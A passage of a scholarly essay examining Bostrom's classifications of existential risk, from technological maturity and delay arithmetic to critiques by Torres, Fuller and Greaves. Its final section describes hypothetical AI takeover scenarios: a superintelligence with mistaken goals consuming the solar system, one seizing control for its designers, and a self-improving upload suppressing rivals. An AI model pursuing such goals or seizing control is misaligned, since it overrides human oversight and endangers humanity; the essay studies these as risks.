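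In a note, Bostrom says a civilization does not have to deploy the relevant technologies to count as mature, as long as it could easily and quickly develop and deploy them if it decided to. A society of superintelligent machines that could rapidly invent them would already be mature. By the same wording, so would a human society that could transform its own biology but chose not to. That society has no clear place in the 2002 scheme. Its members have not become posthuman, so it is neither a shriek nor a whimper, and nothing has thwarted their potential, so it is not a crunch either. By the 2013 definitions it has reached maturity, and the remaining question is whether it makes good use of its capabilities.

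Using technological maturity as the measure let Bostrom describe humanity's failure to develop without saying what people ought to become. He claims that the criteria for human extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, and that value judgements enter only with flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The new measure also fixes a problem with the entry for technological arrest. A civilization that reaches the limit of what is feasible has matured, even if some technology it hoped for turns out to be unattainable.

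The definition still assumes that there is a maximum, or at least a level beyond which further gains hardly matter. People can estimate part of it in advance by using established physics to work out the properties of machines that nobody can yet build. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed this method, and Bostrom had recommended it in 2009. But it would not tell a civilization whether it had reached the maximum. If progress stopped, people might be unable to tell the maximum from an obstacle. The definition also treats productivity and control over nature as a single scale. A civilization might master biology and computing but never leave its own solar system, and Bostrom does not say whether that would be close enough to the maximum.

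Bostrom also makes a larger assumption, that never reaching maturity would be, on the face of it, an enormous loss. He reasons that mature technology could support "astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives", because it would make better use of each unit of matter and energy, and space colonization would bring in far more of both. He no longer needs this value judgement to define stagnation, but he still needs it to explain why anyone should prevent stagnation. He concedes that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition.

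### How much a delay matters

In 2002 Bostrom allowed that a delay of eighty years could be a "shriek", one of his categories of existential risk, if a desirable future has to include people already alive. In 2013 he described a delay of several million years as "brief".

The reasoning behind the change comes from *Astronomical Waste*, a paper Bostrom published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He first estimated the loss from delay for a standard utilitarian, who counts possible future lives as fully as present ones. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star could power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ human minds at any one time, so each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or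 roughly 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still about 10¹⁴ lives a second.

Despite these figures, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small share of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all of it. If the future could last a time *T*, a delay of length *d* loses the fraction *d*/*T*, and is worth accepting if it raises the chance of success by more than about that fraction. If the future could last a billion years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years, which is 1 per cent of it, to make success one percentage point more likely.

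In 2013 he added an argument based on the speed of light. A newly mature civilization starts with one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system, and would take billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain, so what it produces in its early years hardly affects the total. It might do best to save most of its energy until the universe is colder, when some computations would be more efficient. The remark about several million years is part of this argument and concerns how soon a mature civilization gets onto a good long-term track. The same reasoning applies to reaching maturity late, and the definition of permanent stagnation fits this, because it covers only cases where humanity never reaches maturity.

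Torres objected to the word "permanent" because civilization could lie crippled for millions or even billions of years and, if it then recovered, no existential catastrophe would have happened. Bostrom's arithmetic works as a reply if the delay lasts millions of years, at least for a utilitarian. It fails if the delay lasts billions, because the loss would be a large share of the future's potential value. Bostrom could reply that such a long delay would itself do permanent damage. Stars would burn out and the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach, so a civilization that recovered would have much less left to achieve.

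Bostrom also argued that a long-run outlook suits people who hold a person-affecting view, meaning that they care only about particular individuals. After technological maturity, minds that run on computers and people whose bodies technology can maintain might have unlimited lifespans, so their interests would also lie in the distant future. This argument applies only to individuals who live to see maturity, while the people at issue in 2002 were those who die before it.

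Bostrom (2026) returned to existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that explicitly takes their standpoint on when to build superintelligence. About 170,000 of them die every day, and Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have forty years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once is better for existing people than never launching it whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from forty years to sixty, that limit would fall to 33 per cent.

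When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, waiting is usually better, but typically only for a few years. His 2026 model assumes that about a fortieth of the population dies each year, roughly three times the actual rate. On that assumption, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to zero would justify a wait of about five months, whereas the utilitarian he described in 2003 would have waited ten million years.

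Bostrom did not bring back the 2002 category of shrieks in doing so. He presents the interests of existing people as one perspective and leaves the impersonal perspective, in which existential risk is a central concern, for later work. In an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that this later work "might never get done", and that judging the best timing, all things considered, would mean including other factors. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström nevertheless took the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

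### The charge of transhumanism

Torres also asked what "potential" means. One answer, from transhumanism, involves becoming posthuman and ever-increasing productivity, efficiency and population, Torres wrote. An anarcho-primitivist, who rejects agricultural and industrial civilization, might say that life will reach its full potential when people return to the hunting and gathering they gave up about 12,000 years ago. Others might prefer to measure happiness, as Bhutan does, rather than economic output. Torres thought no facts could settle such disputes.

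Torres was discussing the older wording, but the objection also applies to the new standard, technological maturity, because the primitivist does not want to maximize economic productivity or control over nature. If people became contented foragers and never built another city, Bostrom would classify the outcome as permanent stagnation, while the primitivist would consider it a lasting success.

People who don't object to technology might also find the standard too high. Bostrom draws on the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to a shared human project that includes the search for justice and knowledge and the continuation of artistic traditions. Extinction would end that project, but it could continue for a very long time if humanity lived comfortably without ever reaching technological maturity. Adams's view therefore supports preventing extinction more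 clearly than it supports reaching technological maturity.

The sociologist Steve Fuller made the opposite complaint. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller argued that Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst outcomes when he should also ask what radical change might make possible. His model was Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation analyst who planned for life after a nuclear war. In Fuller's account, although the war never came, Kahn's scenarios helped promote racially mixed marriages, environments suited to disabled people, and the thrift of the ecology movement.

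Fuller's argument mostly concerns disasters that kill a large part of humanity and leave the rest to adapt. Bostrom does not count these as existential if humanity can recover. Fuller also accused him of refusing to consider that one might be human without the body of *Homo sapiens*, but the broad sense of "humanity" in the 2013 paper allows for that. Torres doubts the goal, while Fuller dislikes Bostrom's caution in pursuing it. Bostrom's 2003 calculation shows why a transhumanist might be cautious, since if the future could be enormous and delay loses little of it, there is little reason to take risks to reach it sooner.

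Bostrom responds to doubts about the goal by arguing that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that they should keep their options open and improve their ability to choose among them. He wants humanity to reach a state with much better judgement, global coordination and technology than it has now, without corrupting its values on the way, but he does not assume that the shortest path there is the best.

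Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. It could have stayed on the launch pad for a long time, and it could travel through space for a long time, but it cannot stay in mid-air. If the crew hovers to save fuel, the rocket will crash when the fuel runs out. On this analogy, trying to hold society in its present position is not a safe option.

The argument against the primitivist is that a mature civilization could choose to take up foraging, but foragers without science could not choose to become mature. Someone unsure which life is better should therefore prefer to reach maturity first. The argument would not persuade someone who is certain that foraging is best. It also assumes that a return to foraging would still be possible, though by then there might be no wild land left and nobody who knew how to live on it.

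Bostrom also argues from moral uncertainty that people have reason to prevent an event if they are sure it would not be good but unsure whether it would be bad. A primitivist can reject this argument, because on the primitivist view a permanent return to foraging could be very good.

Agreement would not settle the matter either. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but was in fact dismally flawed. Fuller describes how this could happen without a genie. People tend to want the sort of world they think most likely, because that gives them a sense of security. Social psychologists call this tendency adaptive preference formation. A civilization on its way to maturity might learn to approve of whatever it was turning into. Bostrom's condition that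 values must not become corrupted is meant to exclude this, but somebody has to judge which changes corrupt values and which improve them, and a transhumanist and a primitivist would judge differently.

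## The 2013 classes: extinction, stagnation, flawed realization and ruination

Technological maturity gave Bostrom a fixed point around which to arrange his new classes. Humanity can fail before it gets there, arrive in a bad way, or arrive in a good way and lose its prospects later. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom defines the classes as follows:

- Human extinction: humanity goes extinct before it reaches technological maturity.
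- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- Flawed realization: humanity does become technologically mature, but the manner in which it gets there is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, but later developments permanently ruin them.

"Humanity" still means Earth-originating intelligent life, so any of these classes could apply to a society of machines or of a species descended from people.

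Bostrom presents the classes in a table, but they also work as a decision tree. Anyone who imagines a complete future for humanity can classify it by answering these questions:

1. Does humanity ever reach technological maturity? If it does, skip to question 3.
2. Does humanity survive? If not, the outcome is human extinction. If so, it is permanent stagnation.
3. Was the way humanity reached maturity dismally and irremediably flawed? If so, the outcome is flawed realization.
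4. Did later developments permanently ruin humanity's prospects? If so, the outcome is subsequent ruination. If not, no existential catastrophe has happened.

None of the questions is about how quickly an outcome happens. If people became infertile and died out over four centuries, this would fit none of the 2002 classes, but it would be human extinction in the 2013 scheme. Bostrom also stopped listing causes under each class. He divided two of the classes into subclasses, which are also kinds of outcome.

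### Extinction and stagnation

In a note, Bostrom explains that "intelligent" can mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. This answers a question Torres raised about the older definition, which was whether intelligent life from Earth would have survived if a volcanic winter killed all humans but not chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are intelligent in some sense, but they do not develop science, so the outcome counts as human extinction.

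Their descendants might develop it, however. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a new intelligent species would evolve during the billion or so years for which the Earth may stay habitable, and less likely if the disaster also kills the great apes. The new species might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value. He therefore counts the disappearance of humanity as a catastrophe whatever might evolve later, which is sensible for anyone deciding what to prevent. It fits awkwardly with his broad use of "humanity", though, because a species that evolved on Earth and developed science would itself be Earth-originating intelligent life. If it reached maturity, the answer to the first question would be yes, and the death of *Homo sapiens* would only have interrupted humanity's development.

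Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economy and technology and never regains them. Bostrom suggests that this could happen if the disaster permanently destroyed some resource needed for recovery, if the human gene pool degenerated irreversibly, or if someone made a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilization and that people cannot erase from human knowledge. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilization falls and recovers again and again without ever maturing.

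Bostrom had already argued that such a cycle is unlikely to last. In 2013 he added an argument based on the fact that people now live in Earth's first technological cycle. If civilizations typically went through a hundred cycles with similar populations, only about one person in a hundred would live in the first. Living in the first cycle is therefore some evidence that long series of cycles are rare, and that extinction or a breakthrough usually comes sooner. The argument depends on the disputed assumption that people may reason as though they were randomly selected from everyone who ever lives.

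The subclasses do not cover every case of permanent stagnation. A civilization might settle a few thousand star systems and then stop advancing, at a level neither far below the feasible maximum nor close to it. It would count as stagnant because it never reaches maturity, but it has not collapsed and does not fit the description of a plateau. It might also realize a good deal of value. The definition of permanent stagnation does not consider how much value a civilization realizes, so it can include futures that many people would be glad to have.

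The distinction between stagnation and extinction also needs an extra rule, because the definition of human extinction, taken literally, covers most forms of stagnation too. Bostrom notes that recurrent collapse is not literally endless, since it would eventually end in extinction before humanity had matured. Most other forms of stagnation would end the same way. For example, people who could never leave the Earth would die out when the ageing sun made it uninhabitable.

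One solution is to classify an outcome by the event that destroyed humanity's prospects. An example in the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) supports this. A dictatorship takes over the world, and its technology makes it impossible to dislodge, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. Greaves's intuition is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later discovered the truth would only be learning of it. Similarly, if the survivors of a collapse have no real chance of rebuilding, the collapse is the catastrophe and the outcome is permanent stagnation, even if the last survivors die a hundred million years later. But if an asteroid kills survivors who were rebuilding successfully, the outcome is human extinction. Bostrom does not give such a rule, but anyone who adds up the probabilities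 of the classes needs one to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

### What "dismally" and "irremediably" mean

Bostrom defines flawed realization as humanity reaching technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. "Dismally" means that humanity can realize only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realized, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put the flaw right later.

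Bostrom does not say how small a "small part" is. Greaves discusses definitions on which an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the future's value or expected value, and suggests that "large" might mean 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable. A civilization that realizes 30 per cent of what was possible has suffered a catastrophe by the 50 per cent standard but not by the 90 per cent standard. Bostrom's wording seems closer to 90 per cent. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 post by the research group Convergence Analysis, also seems closer to 90 per cent, since it reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. The post classes smaller permanent losses as "non-existential trajectory changes" and adds that these may still be important. On Bostrom's figures, the future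 could be so large that permanently losing 40 per cent of it would be far worse than any disaster in history, yet the outcome would count as "OK" under maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Greaves tests the idea of permanence with a second dictatorship, which rules the whole world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. Greaves does not think so small a chance stops the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. If the regime has mature technology, Bostrom can agree, because a remedy with a 1 per cent chance of working is hardly feasible. He gives no threshold for feasibility, so a regime with a 20 per cent chance of falling would be a borderline case.

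If the regime keeps technology below maturity, the relevant class is permanent stagnation, which by definition requires that humanity never reach maturity. If rebels overthrew the regime after 10,000 years and humanity went on to mature, there would have been no stagnation by Bostrom's wording, although everyone who lived under the regime had good reason to expect it. Unlike flawed realization, which depends on what was feasible, stagnation depends on what eventually happens. This matters less for estimates made in advance, since people can say that the takeover would have a 99 per cent chance of causing permanent stagnation.

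### Wasted maturity and doomed maturity

Flawed realization has two subclasses. In one, unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. For example, the future might be run by machines without consciousness. Bostrom also imagines a world with vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been, or one whose inhabitants are very happy but that lacks something else crucial to a good future. In a note, he suggests that a mature civilization that fails to help suffering wild animals could also count as a flawed realization, if helping them is an important value.

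Bostrom expects general agreement about one example, a small human population that "ekes out a miserable existence within a wrecked ecosystem" while powerful technology lies unused. He says this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed", which is a weaker condition than "irremediably" in his definition. These people might be able to repair the ecosystem at any time and never do it. The outcome would then not be a flawed realization, because the flaw could be remedied. It would not be subsequent ruination either, because nothing would have ruined their prospects. Under the decision tree, no existential catastrophe would have happened, although the future would be as poor as if repair had been impossible.

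Convergence Analysis treats this as a separate possibility, in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Bostrom could count it as flawed realization by arguing that the people's habits and institutions are part of the flaw, and that if these prevent repair for the whole life of the universe, repair was never really feasible. But "irremediable" would then mean little more than "never remedied".

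In ephemeral realization, humanity develops mature technology and at first uses it well, but the good state is bound to degenerate. Bostrom describes it as "a flash of value, followed by perpetual dusk or darkness". This might happen if humanity were already divided when it reached maturity and then split into competing factions. The approach to maturity might have been the last and best chance to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and no one could reunite the factions afterwards. Competition among them, perhaps between machine intelligences or in a race to colonize space, could gradually destroy most of what was valuable. Bostrom thinks war between major powers would be less likely to continue forever, because a treaty or conquest would probably end it. He adds that even if war never broke out, rival powers could waste a great deal through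 spending on weapons and lost opportunities to cooperate.

The "flash" could last a very long time by present standards. Even a golden age of a million years would realize only a tiny part of the possible value, because a newly mature civilization starts with so little of what it could eventually obtain.

### Why Bostrom included ruination

Bostrom says he lists subsequent ruination "for completeness", and that for practical purposes people now living need not worry about it. They can affect what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity gets there with the best possible prospects, which in his scheme means avoiding the other three classes.

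The ruination class still helps in calculating how much it is worth to avoid extinction, stagnation and flawed realization. Let *V* be the value of a future without any existential catastrophe, and let *r* be the probability that ruin follows a good start, meaning one that avoids those three classes. If we suppose for simplicity that ruin leaves nothing of value, a good start is worth (1 − *r*) × *V* on average. That is nearly all of *V* if *r* is 1 per cent, but only half if *r* is 50 per cent.

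Bostrom thinks *r* might be extremely low if humanity gets the start right, for these reasons:

- Once humanity has many self-sustaining colonies in space, a disaster on one planet cannot kill everyone.
- A mature civilization has few dangerous technologies left to discover.
- Such a civilization would be superintelligent or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan against them.
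- If civilizations without a singleton always degenerate, then any civilization that has avoided flawed realization must be able to solve problems of global coordination.

The last reason is partly a matter of definition. If disunity makes decay inevitable, Bostrom counts the resulting disasters as flawed realizations, so they no longer add to the probability of ruination, though they are just as likely as before. He thinks the main remaining source of ruination may be hostile outsiders, such as aliens.

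### Doomed from the start or ruined later

Ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination are the hardest outcomes to tell apart, because in both a flourishing civilization declines permanently. Suppose two civilizations mature, prosper for a million years and then destroy themselves in a war. In the first, several rival powers reached maturity together, and no arrangement could have kept the peace indefinitely. In the second, stable institutions worked well until a very unlikely series of accidents broke them. Under Bostrom's definitions, the first is an ephemeral realization and the second a subsequent ruination. A historian with a complete record of events might still be unable to classify them, because the difference depends on what else could have happened.

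Decay is certain in one of these examples and very unlikely in the other. Suppose a civilization has a 90 per cent chance of decay when it matures, and it does decay. It was not "doomed", because it might have avoided decay, so it does not quite fit the description of ephemeral realization. It also did not have "good future prospects" in the ordinary sense, which the definition of subsequent ruination requires.

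Bostrom closes this gap in his description of subsequent ruination, where he writes that a good start is one that is "not dismally and irremediably flawed". Any start that fails this test therefore leads to flawed realization, and any other start can lead at worst to ruination. In the 90 per cent case, the start was dismally flawed if the civilization could expect to realize only a small part of the possible value. If it also had no feasible way to improve its chances, the flaw was irremediable, and the outcome is an ephemeral realization even though decay was not quite certain. But if it could have repaired its institutions and neglected to, the outcome is a subsequent ruination. This second result is strange, because a civilization with a 90 per cent chance of disaster would count as having had a good start.

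An external danger can also make a civilization's good state ephemeral. Suppose a civilization matures in excellent order while a wave of destruction from a vacuum collapse in another galaxy is a million years away. The civilization is certainly doomed, but Bostrom's definition of flawed realization says that humanity reaches maturity "in a way that" is flawed, and nothing was wrong with how this civilization matured. On that wording, the arrival of the wave is a subsequent ruination.

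This reading also fits his reasons for separating the classes. He thought that people living before humanity reaches maturity could do something about flawed realization, because they can influence how humanity gets there. They cannot influence a wave that began in another galaxy. If a disaster counts as a flawed realization when the fault lies in how humanity reached maturity, then the class consists of disasters that earlier generations might have prevented.

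If decay was inevitable from the start, the existential catastrophe had already happened during the golden age. The people living then might not have known, like the subjects of Greaves's first dictatorship. Bostrom's 2002 account of whimpers left it unclear whether the disaster was the decline itself or the earlier choice that made it inevitable. By making ephemeral realization part of flawed realization in 2013, he in effect dated the disaster to the earlier choice.

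### From the old classes to the new

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) apply the later standard of technological maturity to the 2002 scheme, writing that in each of its four classes humanity fails to reach this maturity in a "stable" manner. This describes the overlap between the schemes fairly well, but the 2002 definitions depend on posthumanity. A society of enhanced beings might fall well short of technological maturity, and people with mature technology might never enhance themselves, so the classes correspond only approximately.

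Bostrom did not publish a conversion table. The one below is derived from his definitions.

| 2002 class | What happens | 2013 class |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | a sudden disaster ends intelligent life before maturity | human extinction |
| Bang | a sudden disaster ends a mature civilization that had good prospects | subsequent ruination |
| Crunch | human life continues, but humanity never matures | permanent stagnation |
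| Shriek | a mature posthuman world is narrow from the start | flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| Whimper | the way humanity reached maturity makes gradual decay inevitable | flawed realization (ephemeral) |
| Whimper | a mature civilization with good prospects slowly loses them | subsequent ruination |
| No class | intelligent life dies out slowly before posthumanity | human extinction |
| Shriek, if the future must include people now alive | a good posthuman world arrives after they have died | no class |

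Bangs and whimpers are each split between two classes. Bangs are divided by whether extinction comes before or after technological maturity, and whimpers are divided by cause. Of Bostrom's two 2002 whimpers, the loss of humanity's values through evolution belongs mostly under ephemeral realization, because it follows from the lack of a singleton. Conquest by aliens belongs under subsequent ruination, along with the sudden destruction of a mature civilization. Speed no longer affects the classification, so a civilization that falls over a million years can be in the same class as one that falls in a day.

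Some cases do not follow the table's main correspondences. If a posthuman government permanently stopped research far below the feasible maximum and allowed only a narrow way of life, the result would be a shriek in the 2002 scheme but permanent stagnation in the 2013 one. The wrecked ecosystem might be a crunch by the 2002 definition, if its people could never become posthuman, but Bostrom classes it as a flawed realization because they have mature technology. If rival mature powers were bound to fight and killed everyone in a day, the war would be a bang in the old scheme and an ephemeral realization in the new one.

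### Facts and values

Bostrom treats extinction and stagnation as matters of fact. Whether humanity died out before maturity, for example, is a question of fact, though the facts may be hard to establish and the standard for maturity, "close to the feasible maximum", is vague. He treats flawed realization and ruination as requiring a value judgement, because one can't decide whether a mature civilization realizes only a small part of the possible value without knowing what is valuable.

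Bostrom compares existential risk with concepts such as "democracy". People can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without a theory of politics, but they cannot decide whether some countries are democracies without taking a position on what matters. Similarly, nearly everyone would recognize the wrecked ecosystem as a flawed realization, but people might argue indefinitely about whether a civilization that had altered human nature beyond recognition was one.

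Greaves discusses whether a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe would be better. The researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had suggested that it might have advantages, one being that some scientific settings discourage talk of values. Greaves sees no clear advantage in either a descriptive or an evaluative definition, because people with different values would still disagree. With a descriptive definition, they can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, whereas with an evaluative one, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify.

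Bostrom's scheme combines the two kinds of disagreement. A primitivist can agree that a permanent return to foraging is stagnation, and therefore an existential catastrophe, and still welcome it. But if the same person admires a mature civilization that Bostrom considers dismal, they will deny that it is an existential catastrophe. So two people can give different estimates of the total existential risk even if they agree about every fact and disagree only about which mature civilizations are worth having.

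### Extinction that might be good

In 2002, Bostrom made an exception for any extinction that really was better than continued existence. In 2013 he dropped the exception and counted all premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though some cases may be "relatively benign" according to some theories of value. He thinks most existential catastrophes would probably be bad, all things considered, but one might be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen.

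Greaves lists several views that could lead someone to think extinction would not be very bad: that possible future people have little or no claim to be born, that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without them. Greaves argues that people who hold such views still have a use for a broad concept of existential catastrophe, since they are likely to dread a permanent worldwide tyranny. The 2013 scheme lets them use the same classes as everyone else.

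The disadvantage is that following maxipok now means preventing some outcomes that may not be bad. Bostrom himself says in a note that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", for the fairly unlikely case that it decides, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end is preferable to going on. He warns that having these means might benefit humanity only if it were already wise enough not to use them by mistake.

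The decision tree treats a choice to end humanity's existence differently depending on whether humanity has reached maturity. Before maturity, the outcome is human extinction, however good people's reasons. After maturity, the choice is an existential catastrophe only if it ruins good prospects, and if people were right that continued existence would be worse, they had no good prospects to ruin. This difference follows from the definitions, and Bostrom does not defend it. His argument that people may now be badly confused about what is valuable can support it, because extinction would leave no one to correct a mistake.

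In what Torres calls the "Problem of Good Extinction", natural selection turns people over millions of years into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, which is wiser, fitter, more intelligent and more altruistic. It invents technologies that could destroy the universe and finds ways to ensure that nobody ever misuses them. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so anyone who defines an existential risk as a threat to the existence of the human species must call this a catastrophe. Torres notes that Bostrom's definition avoids the problem, because the new species is still intelligent life from Earth. In the 2013 scheme, humanity has not gone extinct, and the question is whether the new species reaches maturity and makes good use of it. The "relatively benign" extinctions that Bostrom does count are those that leave no such successor.

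Torres argues that Bostrom's broad wording has the opposite fault, the "Problem of Bad Extinction". In Torres's example, somebody uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies create a society of superhuman minds with the same beliefs. These minds kill all the humans, colonize the universe and live happily from then on. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and kept its potential, at least as transhumanists understand it, so Bostrom's definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe. Torres thinks that this is plainly wrong and that Bostrom would agree.

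By the 2013 definitions, the extremists' descendants are part of humanity and have reached maturity, so the result depends on the third question. Bostrom could answer that a future built on one fanatic's beliefs probably lacks most of what makes a future valuable. But that answer is hard to defend if these minds do flourish, and anyone who still objects to the killing of every human must then do so on other grounds. Torres tentatively proposes defining the group at risk as the present population or any future population that "we care about". Under that definition, the murder of humanity by happy fanatics would be a catastrophe, but the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* would not. However, even extinction would then depend on a value judgement, and the scheme would lose the advantage that people with different values can agree on when extinction has occurred.

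### The genie

In Bostrom's example of the genie, the only existential risk is that humanity makes an unwise wish, because the genie is fully reliable and there is no doubt about what will happen. The uncertainty is about which outcomes are bad, whereas most discussions of risk assume that people know this and are unsure whether those outcomes will happen.

The example rests on Bostrom's argument from moral uncertainty, which he illustrates with a smaller case. Suppose people know that an event will reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects, but they don't know whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. He thinks they have reason to prefer that the event not happen. He treats this moral doubt like uncertainty about facts, the kind that made the first atomic test an existential risk. He therefore counts a future as an existential risk if people reasonably judge that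 it might be existentially bad, even if nothing would in fact be wrong with it.

This makes the concept very broad. People who are deeply unsure about what is valuable could doubt every future the genie might provide, including the one that is actually best. The principle gives them a reason to avoid choices they could never revise, though it does not tell them which future to choose. If humanity could go back to the genie and change its wish, a bad choice would not be irremediable, so it would not be a flawed realization by Bostrom's definition.

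## Where risks from AI were placed

AI is the hardest danger to place in either of Bostrom's schemes because he defines existential risk by what happens to Earth-originating intelligent life. Unlike an asteroid, a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, and it might survive. AI is also the most scattered danger, since in 2002 he mentioned it under all four classes and again as a defence against other risks.

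### AI in the classes of 2002

The fourth-ranked bang is a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people mistakenly giving the first superintelligence the wrong goals, for instance by turning a subgoal into an overriding one. In his example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into "a giant calculating device", killing the person who asked. The machine need not be hostile to do this, but it does need enough power, which Bostrom explicitly assumes it would have.

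Three of the shrieks can involve AI or uploads. In one, uploads arrive before human-level AI. An upload is easier to improve than a brain because engineers can run it faster, give it more hardware or streamline its design. A smarter upload is also better at designing its successor. If this feedback were sudden, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everyone else stayed at roughly the same level, and it could then stop others from uploading. The posthuman world might then reflect the preferences of a single egoist, which Bostrom thinks could at worst be "worse than worthless".

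Bostrom describes flawed superintelligence in a single sentence, as one that takes over and pursues the faulty goals that people gave it by mistake. The other AI shriek, which he mentions under repressive world regimes, can happen without a programming error. A small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, the machine becomes powerful enough to take over the world, and the future reflects the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Whether this counts as a shriek depends on what those values are.

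Bostrom does not explain why a faulty superintelligence appears under both bangs and shrieks, but the machine annihilates humankind in the bang entry, while the shriek entry leaves open whether anyone survives. In a note, he calls it extremely unlikely that robots of roughly human ability would exterminate people in a conventional war.

Bostrom's list of crunches includes AI only in a note, about a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. In the journal version, he wrote that it was "questionable" whether this "could count as a whimper". The text on his website also says "whimper", but he almost certainly meant a crunch, because the note is in the list of crunches and a whimper needs a posthuman civilization, which this superintelligence prevents. He adds that the superintelligence would have to be too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself, since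 otherwise the outcome would be a shriek. That condition makes sense for a crunch, which requires that posthumanity never arrive, but not for a whimper.

### The evolutionary whimper

The whimper that worried Bostrom most, evolution eroding humanity's potential or values, also largely involves uploads and AI. He set out the argument in an eleven-step appendix, which he offered as a suggestive narrative rather than a proof.

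The first four steps explain why evolution could become fast and need not have good results. Life on Earth has gone from simple replicators to people, but this is a single case, and nobody could have observed a case in which intelligent observers never evolved. Humans seem to have stopped evolving only because their generations are at least fifteen years or so apart. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources. They could also foresee some of the competition and redesign themselves in advance.

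The next four steps of the argument concern competition in a posthuman economy, where the activities that people value may not be the ones that pay best. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive things, would lose ground to rivals who spend everything on growth. Play evolved among primates because it was useful, but useful activities in the future may be worth nothing to anyone, and the beings that perform them may not be conscious.

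Bostrom distinguishes two ways the hobbyists could lose. Without secure property rights, they would die out. If property rights were almost perfectly secure, they would keep what they had, and only their share of the total would fall. For example, if they started with half of all resources and their rivals' wealth grew one percentage point a year faster, after a thousand years they would hold roughly one part in 20,000, although they might be no poorer than before. Bostrom thinks that whether this shrinking share is a whimper depends on how much potential is lost.

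The remedy in the last three steps is for a society to change what evolution rewards, for example by taxing everyone who is not a hobbyist. But a society that did this would eventually lose to one that did not, so the policy has to apply everywhere. This may require a singleton, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, which could still contain many independent groups and ways of life. If no singleton forms, and evolution doesn't happen to favour what people value, the outcome may be a whimper.

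Bostrom (2004) described this outcome in more detail in *The Future of Human Evolution*. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads hire specialist modules to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and eventually to run their lives, because hiring is cheaper than keeping the abilities themselves. Competition eliminates uploads that insist on doing everything themselves. The economy may end up full of intricate systems, some far smarter than any human but none conscious. Bostrom calls this "an uninhabited society". He objects to the lack of consciousness, not to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks silicon is as good a basis for a mind as neurons. In another scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious but do only repetitive drudgery that slightly raises some measure of output.

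Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that evolution would preserve humour, art and play as advertisements. A good joke may be evidence of a good brain, much as a peacock's tail attracts peahens because only a fit bird can grow one. First, however, much display in nature serves courtship, and advanced minds may reproduce by copying instead. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would certify its qualities using fewer resources than any display. Third, some displays that consume many resources are worthless in themselves, like the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their wealth. Bostrom does not predict that the whimper will happen, only that past progress gives no good reason to rule it out. The same article still lists self-improving AI with badly chosen goals among the dangers that could end the human world in a bang.

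### Superintelligence as a defence

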